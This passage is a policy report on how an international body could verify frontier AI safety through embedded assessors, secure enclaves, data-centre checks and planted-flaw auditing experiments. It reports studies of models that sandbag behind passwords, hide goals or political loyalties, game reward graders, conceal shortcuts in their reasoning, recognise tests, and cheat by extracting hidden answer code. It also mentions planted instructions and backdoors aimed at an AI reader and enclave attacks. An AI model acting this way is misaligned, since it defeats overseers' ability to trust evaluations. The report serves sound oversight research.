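Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing office gossip as fact, but it also weakens the case for talking to staff, because Apollo would struggle to establish on its own what employees know and the documents omit. An international body could accept the same rule for its public report if its members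 could still read the unconfirmed statements in private.

The ban on Transluce publishing results from internal-only models is a much bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to allow further training. A company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released, and the public would not learn of a dangerous result from it. OpenAI's overseers would know, because the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but under the published terms no government or international body gets a copy.

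A company could do still more damage by withdrawing from an assessment altogether. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes anything, as one way to make assessments less frightening for companies. Suppose ten companies host assessments and three of them have serious weaknesses. If two of those three withdraw without anyone hearing about it, the public sees one bad report in eight, rather than three in ten, and concludes that serious weaknesses are much less common than they are. A company should therefore be able to withdraw only if the evaluator may announce that it did.

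### The auditors due by the end of December

The White House has started a parallel system. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines the administration and the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

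The auditors have no deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, so an auditor that hopes to keep the work has a reason to please the company. Still, six companies are due to have an outside auditor with some standing to ask questions, whereas only OpenAI and Anthropic have hosted embedded assessors.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting the accord. He finds this plausible but notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. A company could therefore satisfy the White House with much less than employee-like access. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, and a California law requires developers to regularly send the state summaries of their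 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use.

### What would change if the assessor were international?

The body could use embedded assessors to check compliance with a halt as well as model safety, and Charnock and colleagues list future pacing commitments among the things such assessors could eventually check. But the 2026 pilots all relied on relationships between private organisations, and an international body would differ from METR or Apollo in several ways.

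Nationality is the most immediate obstacle for an international body. OpenAI approves every member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company that applied the same screening to the body's staff could turn away anyone from a rival state, and the American rule on deemed exports might require it to. Cooling-off periods wouldn't help much, because they restrict moves to competitors and a Chinese or American official would return to a government ministry. The body could avoid part of the problem by commissioning an existing evaluator to read the code on site and report its findings, which are much less likely to count as controlled technology. The Chinese government would then have to trust an American nonprofit, though it might do so more readily if a Chinese organisation had the same access to Chinese companies.

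An international body's legal immunity could make companies more willing to talk to it. A private evaluator's papers can end up in court. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. A treaty protects the UN's archives from search and seizure, and an American law of 1945 gives similar protection to the archives of other international organisations that the president designates. Plaintiffs could still demand the company's own records, but they couldn't get the body's notes on them. However, companies would find it hard to sue the body over a leak. A body outside the UN would have somewhat weaker protection, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the 1945 law gives international organisations no more immunity from lawsuits than foreign governments have, and foreign governments can be sued over commercial activities.

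The body would also have to decide when to tell governments what it finds. Transluce takes its concerns to OpenAI's executives and board committee, so knowledge of a weakness in the company's defences stays inside the company while engineers fix it. An international body answers to states, and reporting to all of them at once would reveal the weakness to every intelligence service that might exploit it. The body could tell the company and its home government immediately, and the other parties after a fixed delay, perhaps 30 days. It would need an exception to this delay for a model that had escaped its developer's control, because other countries might have to defend themselves against it.

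Finally, a company can end or shrink a voluntary assessment whenever the questions become uncomfortable. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access, and Apollo's only real remedy in December was to complain in public. That works for a well-known organisation with sympathetic journalists, but only if the company cares about the publicity. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and it would presumably say the same about an international body. A treaty could oblige governments to maintain access by making permission for a training run lapse if the company withdraws the agreed access. The treaty would have to list that access in detail, or the body would soon have the same dispute as Apollo, but with a government instead of a company.

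## Can a secret model be tested without revealing it?

A company that hosts embedded assessors has to trust them to keep its secrets. It could instead let a machine examine the secret and report only the answer to an agreed question. Nuclear scientists began building such machines in the 1990s, and AI researchers first tested their own version in 2024.

### A box with a red light and a green light

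In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium the two countries had taken out of their weapons programmes, some of it still in secret forms. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the usual instruments could have revealed weapons secrets to any inspector who saw the raw readings. The two countries were also bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and many inspectors came from states without them.

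The technical team developed an information barrier, a combination of shielding, electronics and procedures that lets only a simple answer out. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. A container goes into a closed box, where detectors measure its gamma rays and neutrons. The system then checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade (less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239), and whether there is more of it than an agreed amount. A green light means yes and a red light means no.

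The computers in the box have no hard drives, and they hold the secret readings only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone breaks in during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power. The operator can only press a few switches.

The host, the state that owns the plutonium, must be sure that the box leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the green light isn't rigged to come on whatever is inside. These needs conflict because the inspector would ideally open the box and look at the readings, while the host would rather be the one to build the box.

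Langner and colleagues' partial solution was an open mode, in which the inspector could measure non-secret plutonium and see all the data. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode it was in, so it should have behaved the same way in both. But the open samples could be quite unlike the secret ones, and the inspector couldn't check a secret sample without learning the secret. Two American prototypes also developed faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers had no diagnostic information, and tracing them took a long time.

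The parties also had to decide who would supply the equipment. If the IAEA did, the Americans and Russians would examine it by undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have to make sure they hadn't tampered with it. A state that rejected the equipment might not give a reason or even return it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but were still working out the details in 2002, when Washington and Moscow declared the project complete. Scientists from both countries continued the work, and by 2010 they had demonstrated a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials. The IAEA never authenticated it for its own use. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled their technical disputes with more time, but the political will ran out first.

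### Comparing warheads without measuring them

The box could identify weapons-grade plutonium but not a warhead. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a test that avoids recording the secret. The inspector compares each item with a warhead chosen at random from a deployed missile, because that warhead is very likely to be real.

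A beam of neutrons passes through the item, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads about 400 where a real warhead lets through 600 neutrons, and about 750 where it lets through 250. Every detector then reads about 1,000 for a real warhead, and the inspector sees a uniform image. A fake lets through different numbers of neutrons, so some readings differ from 1,000.

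Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the count, which is 32 for a total of 1,000. The host has to give its starting counts the same kind of random variation. The totals then vary in the same way however the host split them, so they reveal nothing about the warhead.

The host could cheat by preparing the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the missile's warhead and which to use on the item under test. A set prepared for a fake gives the wrong reading if the inspector uses it on the real warhead. A cheating host therefore has a 50% chance of going undetected in each round, and about a 3% chance of going undetected through five rounds.

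Glaser and Goldston's group later tried the method on blocks of steel and aluminium, which are very different from a warhead. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles and bombers, so their checks are not good enough for monitoring warheads directly. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a recent exercise in Vienna on monitoring warheads without exposing classified information. After three decades, the technology is still not part of a treaty.

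### How an enclave could test an AI model

For AI, the equivalent of the box is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose owner cannot read or alter what runs inside it. The chip's manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies exactly which program and data the chip is running by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

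Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, published a procedure for testing a secret model with secret questions. An international body could use it like this:

1. **The two sides agree on the programs and the form of the result.** The developer supplies a dummy model so that the body can write tests that will work on the real one. Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Both sides have to trust that list and the tool.
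2. **One side rents a machine and starts the enclave.** It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it. Both sides have to trust that the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer will not conspire against them.
3. **Each side checks the attestation.** It sends a fresh random number, which the chip has to include in its signed reply, so nobody can reuse an old reply. It then compares the software's hash with one that it has calculated by building the same software from public code. Both have to trust the manufacturer's signing keys and the chip's lowest layer of software, which is secret.
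4. **The developer loads its encrypted weights and the body loads its encrypted tests.** Only the enclave can decrypt them. The developer has to trust that the enclave has no flaw that would let the weights out, and the body has to trust that the developer has loaded the right model.
5. **Both sides approve the run, and the enclave releases the agreed result.** The developer has to be satisfied that the result can't carry its secrets out. The body has to be satisfied that the test measures what it needs to know.
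6. **The enclave shuts down.** The chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted everything in its memory. Both sides rely on the software they checked in step 3 not having sent a copy elsewhere.

The developer can judge the risk in step 5 partly from the size of the result. A thousand pass-or-fail answers take up 125 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. An evaluator would need about eight billion tests of that size to extract the whole model. A result that includes the model's full answers gives more help to anyone trying to imitate the model.

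### What researchers have demonstrated

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using no secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The process took 28 minutes. The computers took 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could also see the model's entire design, which a company would not normally allow.

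In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge built a version that publishes its results and tested it on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with public weights. Their enclave publishes a signed record that links the hash of the model and the hash of the tests to the score. Anyone can confirm that a particular model got a particular score without seeing the model or the tests. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on an AI chip. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from using ordinary processors. The team expected the overhead to fall to as little as five times on AI chips with their own enclaves.

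Google then tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights it keeps private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests in August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one test with questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

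Keeping test questions secret also helps prevent them from accidentally entering a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models it examined. But AVERI's staff still had only black-box evidence about Gemini, because they judged the model by reading its answers. Google's technical report describes the method but gives no scores.

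The Gemini pilot also required more trust than the six steps suggest. Rewriting all of Google's code with public components would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code. Google's service signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so in step 2 the evaluator had to trust the company it was testing. A nonprofit working with Google accepted this, but a Chinese official checking an American company would probably refuse.

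Model size is the other obstacle. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone, and the links between them would need protection too. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak secrets. Trask and colleagues call clusters of enclaves the next milestone. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, before the Gemini pilot, calls for significant efficiency improvements before developers can use such methods on frontier models. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

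### What is still mostly a proposal

Researchers would also like to use enclaves for white-box tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. An auditor could record the values inside a model and push its internal representations in a chosen direction, while the system monitored and restricted outgoing data. This would give an international body some of the deeper evidence it needs without a copy of the weights. But recordings of a model's internals can be very large, so the developer couldn't rely on small outputs to protect its secrets, and somebody would have to decide which recordings were safe to release.

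With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a chip's manufacturer. The developer publishes a hash of its model, runs the model itself, and produces a mathematical proof that this exact model gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks cryptographers already have ways to convince outsiders that an event took place without disclosing a model's weights or data.

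The main difficulty is computing time. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. A system called zkLLM could prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes, according to the 2024 paper that introduced it. At 15 minutes each, a test of 1,000 questions would take more than ten days on one machine, and frontier models are much larger. Newer systems may well be faster. The developer also sees the questions, because it runs the model. The body would therefore have to get the model's hash before revealing the questions, and could never use them again.

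The most ambitious idea is to have an AI system read the secret files. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI suggested in 2024 that an AI trusted by both sides could check complex properties and disclose only the answer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats that AI could conduct evaluations without leaking sensitive data if it had the right capabilities and supporting software.

Suppose a company loads its incident reports and internal messages into an enclave along with a language model. The body asks whether any employee reported that an AI agent had tried to switch off its monitoring. The enclave returns "yes", "no" or "unclear" and erases everything, including the model that read the files. This avoids a problem with human inspectors, who can't unlearn a training method they have seen. It could also help with OpenAI's Slack messages, which its embedded assessors can't read, because the system could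 search them without showing anyone the private ones.

However, the company might plant text in the files instructing the AI to answer "no", and the AI's supplier might have hidden a backdoor in it. METR found AI agents often unreliable when it used them to analyse OpenAI's records, and its staff could at least read the transcripts themselves. Each side could bring its own AI, and two cleared experts could read only the passages on which the systems disagreed. The two sides could also add invented incidents to the files to see whether each system finds them. But invented incidents may be easier to find than real ones, just as the open plutonium samples could differ from the secret ones.

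### Checking a whole data centre

Testing one model doesn't show what else a company has been running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. It draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think a full version of any layer could work alone, and that several together would cover one another's weak points.

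| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record traces of a chip's work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip's manufacturer, and may have to replace insecure chips | Some features are common, but the security problems are unsolved |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Needs research, but could fit some existing chips |
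| Sensors, such as power meters | Check that the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Fake records might pass, and the analysis needs separate trusted computers | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Available soonest |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well | Available soonest |
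| National intelligence | Look for violations with spies, hacking and intercepts | Other countries can't easily check the findings | States already do it |

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the first three layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. An international body could therefore start with the least technical layers.

The technical layers share a basic method. A data centre records hashes of its work as it happens, which commits it to a record of that work without revealing the content. A verifier later picks some of the work at random, and the owner supplies the original data to a trusted computer. That computer checks that the data match the hashes and can rerun the work to see whether it gives the same result.

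The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks all miss the false ones is (1 − p)^n. With 1% of the records false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 0.1% false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. But in a data centre with a million chips, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough for the kind of large project Baker and colleagues want to detect.

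Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the hashes. One uses the enclave features that some leading AI chips already have, and the other adds new devices to the network to record all the traffic. Either way, the owner would later supply the original data in a neutral data centre like the one they propose for secret tests. Harack and colleagues think the network devices might take only several months of focused work, whereas adding new features to AI chips would take several years. States could make the simpler devices together in older factories, but they can't check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

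A state could also make secret training difficult instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into sets of, say, 128 that can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything else. The slow link can carry a model's text answers but not the constant exchange of data that training across many sets needs. The inspector wouldn't have to see any code, but someone would have to keep monitoring the cables.

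The three approaches in the US-China paper by Shih and colleagues help sort these ideas. Signed test results and zero-knowledge proofs fit best under proof-based verification; network taps, power meters and slow links under infrastructure-based verification; and embedded assessors under oversight. The two technical approaches would help most where neither country would admit the other's experts, but they are less mature than oversight.

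Engineers had begun building parts of this by mid-2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot of network taps and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to break them, has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies would benefit from the field's growth, and the paper reports no results from either project. Tests on racks are also very different from verification in a data centre run by a government that wants to cheat.

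### Is the tested model the one in use?

A hash can be used to check that a model in use is the one that was tested. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that serves users refuses to load a model whose hash does not match the published record, and it signs each answer. But the company would have to run every copy in an enclave, including the ones its own staff use. Otherwise, outsiders could try to recognise a model from its answers, though *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for more rigorous study of the limits of such techniques.

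A hash also changes if a developer changes even one weight, so a company that updates its model every week would need a new test every week or a rule about which changes are small enough to skip. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave compress a model and sign a statement that links the two versions. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it is as capable as the original. The compressed Llama scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version under somewhat different settings.

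A model changes constantly during training, so the body could test several checkpoints, selecting them with a random choice like the inspector's in the warhead test. The developer would publish the hash of each checkpoint as it was saved, and the body would later pick some to test. The developer couldn't then prepare one harmless checkpoint for the test. After the test, though, the developer could still give the model more tools or computing time, which can make the same weights more capable.

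### Who holds the machine?

Enclaves protect best against an attacker who can't touch the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on them, and in October 2025 academic researchers described another, called TEE.fail. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for an enclave that does not exist.

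Who bears the risk therefore depends on where the machine is kept. The developer might forge the result if it keeps the machine, and the body's staff might steal the weights if the body does. A neutral data centre with guards from both sides would reduce these risks better than a rented cloud server, though nobody has built one. Scher and Thiergart's doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state still seems reasonable, even though manufacturers can fix known flaws.

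China would also have to trust American manufacturers, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several brands of enclave so that each party can rely on the brand it trusts. This makes the result more credible but the model less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model. Suppose two brands each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that both are broken, which would let someone forge both results, is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one leaks the model rises to almost 10%. The body might use several brands for small models and a single guarded machine for the most dangerous model.

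### Questions the parties have to agree on in advance

An enclave runs only what both sides have approved. This works for a fixed test, but an investigator who finds something odd will want to ask new questions. The parties could approve each new round separately, though Trask and colleagues think that legal agreements and code review are already the main bottleneck. Standard contracts and a library of approved tests would speed up approval, but companies could prepare for tests they had seen.

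A secret test also poses a risk to the developer, because a rival state could claim to be measuring safety while looking for military uses. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations" to show that a secret test does what its owner says and nothing else, though they accept that these may never be perfect. Even short answers can reveal too much, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from more than a million. The parties should therefore limit both the number of questions and their subjects.

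A "fail" with no explanation is also hard to act on. The developer would want to know what went wrong, but the body would not want to reveal its question. Langner and colleagues faced a similar problem and considered giving the host private access to error codes. The body could likewise tell the developer which category of test the model had failed, then check the repair with different questions.

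### Evidence that never went in

An attestation shows what a company loaded into the enclave but not what the company left out. A company could load genuine logs from nine of its ten agent systems, and every signature would be valid. If the only report of an incident were in the tenth system's logs, the AI reader would truthfully answer that it had found none.

Early commitments would make this harder. If the company published a hash of its logs every day, it could not later rewrite them or drop a bad week without leaving a gap. The body could also compare the logs with the data centre's power use and network traffic to see whether any work was missing. But a company can leave an incident out of its records from the start, or do the work on computers it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem from checking declared work, and propose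 detecting it through methods that include whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The body might learn of the tenth system only from an employee who knows about it.

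## How much does restricted access weaken a safety finding?

An international body that relied on cleared experts, embedded assessors or enclaves would usually see less than the developer can, so it would need to know how far to discount its findings. Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors with different kinds of access to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score the auditors, which nobody can do with a real frontier model.

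In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit (cited in Lamerton and Roger 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). Experiments since then mostly support that view, but the gains from deeper access have been uneven.

### Four teams and a planted goal

Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to seek high marks from automated graders, even where the graders' preferences differed from what users wanted, and to conceal this goal. Four teams then tried to identify the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites the three successes as a starting point.

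With only four teams, if one was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two an international body should ask for. Later experiments varied them separately.

### Questions and answers only

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, set by staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and their collaborators. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One group prepared five models, two that hid their abilities and three that were honest. Of the two that hid their abilities, Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the prompt indented its list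 of tools by the usual four spaces. Two of the honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, which the group had added to mislead the auditors.

The auditors had 160 person-hours and the models' weights, but knew nothing about how the models were trained. They relied mainly on two black-box methods, reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and accused all three honest models of hiding their abilities. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact hiding its abilities. A body that followed this advice would have blocked three honest models and approved a deceptive one.

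Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the search many times. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent searched each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each search it could make ten guesses, and the search succeeded if any was right.

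With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. It did better with tools that supplied the opening words of the model's answer or made the model continue raw text outside the chat format, but only when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. The best of these reached 58%. Public chat services often don't offer these tools, but they are black-box tools, so an international body could request them without access to the model's weights.

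These rates give a rough idea of how much a clean report lowers the chance that a model has a hidden flaw. Suppose one model in ten has such a flaw, and auditors never report a flaw in a sound model. A clean report from auditors who catch 35.5% of flaws lowers the chance only from 10% to 6.7%. With the tools that catch 58%, it falls to 4.5%. An audit that caught 95% would reduce it to about 0.6%.

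Real auditors could do better or worse than this agent. It knew that every model had a planted behaviour, which a real auditor would not know. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor would probably find more.

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower flaw. They trained small Qwen models to encourage users with extreme views to act on them if that would help a particular politician. The models behaved normally with everyone else. The planted behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it.

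The researchers then gave auditors five levels of knowledge. Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, some knew what triggered the behaviour, and some knew which politician the model favoured. At the three lowest levels, auditors applied five black-box techniques to seven versions of the model and didn't detect the loyalty in any of 3,150 answers. Knowing the trigger didn't help, but knowing the politician helped a little, as direct questions then exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of answers. This suggests that government intelligence about who might have tampered with a model could help auditors more than extra time with it.

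### Looking inside the model

White-box access has produced mixed results. Taylor and colleagues' auditors tried probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal values. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, and guesses based on them would have been somewhat better than the guesses the auditors made from transcripts. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

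In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the agent's success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, meant to push the models towards honesty, made them admit to faults they did not have, which misled the agent. Another tool picked up signs of programming-contest formats inside a model whose hidden habit was to hard-code the answers to programming tests, but the agent saw this clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles. The poor results may therefore be due as much to the agent as to the tools.

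The evidence is stronger for retraining a model, another form of deeper access. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example of a test question restored much of its hidden ability, and the auditors correctly identified it as hiding that ability. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. The researchers tried it after the game, and it worked on Oak too. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score after retraining doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

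The body may not need to prove why a model scored low. To find out what the model can do, it can test the model before and after retraining and use the higher score. Charnock and colleagues put this kind of retraining at the middle of their three access levels, so a company could allow it without handing over the model's weights.

Models trained to hide their abilities until given a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide them for reasons of their own. The auditors also need a correct answer to train the model on. For a weapons test, that answer would itself be dangerous, and cleared experts might have to write it.

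### Training records

Lamerton and Roger also searched the training data for the planted loyalty. They mixed the harmful conversations with harmless ones, drew 100 at random and had an AI monitor rate how worrying each one was. The monitor picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell. Black-box auditors who examined the finished models without knowing which politician was involved found nothing.

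The well-equipped teams may have done so well in 2025 because they had the training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues' agent lacked even when it could read a model's internals. If so, the data helped more than the weights, but nobody has tested this by giving some teams only the data and others only the weights.

A small sample would not be enough for a real inspection. Lamerton and Roger cite research that found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a company's dataset had 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have only a 0.25% chance of including one. The body would need to read about 120,000 documents for a 95% chance. It would have to run its own search over the whole dataset, perhaps in an enclave, rather than rely on a selection or a list of topics.

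Even a complete search of the training records could miss data that misaligns a model. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still have this effect. The records are most useful for finding material that a screener would recognise as harmful.

### When the written reasoning misleads

Companies increasingly let outside evaluators read a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of how misleading this can be. During an earlier, small training run that was not part of any model Google released, a penalty for earning a high score without doing the task properly accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

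During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, according to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of its shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model was probably taking more shortcuts by the end, but someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had cut them by more than half. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled. This calculation is approximate because the report's figures for words, solutions and silent shortcuts measure different things.

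Two other kinds of evidence would have corrected the mistake. An auditor who compared the reasoning with the solutions could have seen them moving in opposite directions. An auditor with the training records could have learned that the penalty had reached the reasoning, and stopped treating the reasoning as a reliable guide. Google could also compare the run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

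Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An international body should ask every developer whether any part of training has penalised a model's reasoning, but it can't fully rely on the answer. Google's penalty was an accident, so a company could honestly say no and be wrong.

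Cheng notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests also mislead if a model behaves differently because it recognises them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model in each closed family did best. The researchers chose the wording of their questions to get the best performance from each model, so the results measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

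Findings made with internal access give some idea of how much evaluators miss without it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a report in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Someone who could only read the model's answers would have missed many of these cases, because models often don't mention that they suspect a test.

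It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In some experiments, raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of models with public weights. The body would therefore know that a good test result might overstate a model's safety, but not by how much.

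Even in a secure enclave, the model reads the questions and may notice that they look like a test. Logs of how a company's own staff use a model would be more informative because they show the model doing real work. This is a strong reason for the body to ask for internal safety evidence even if it can run any test it likes.

### What deeper access did not settle

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR early access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, but not the weights. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

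| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Access to the weights would probably not have helped much, because the range depends on how cheating is counted. METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on. Partly based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, it still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

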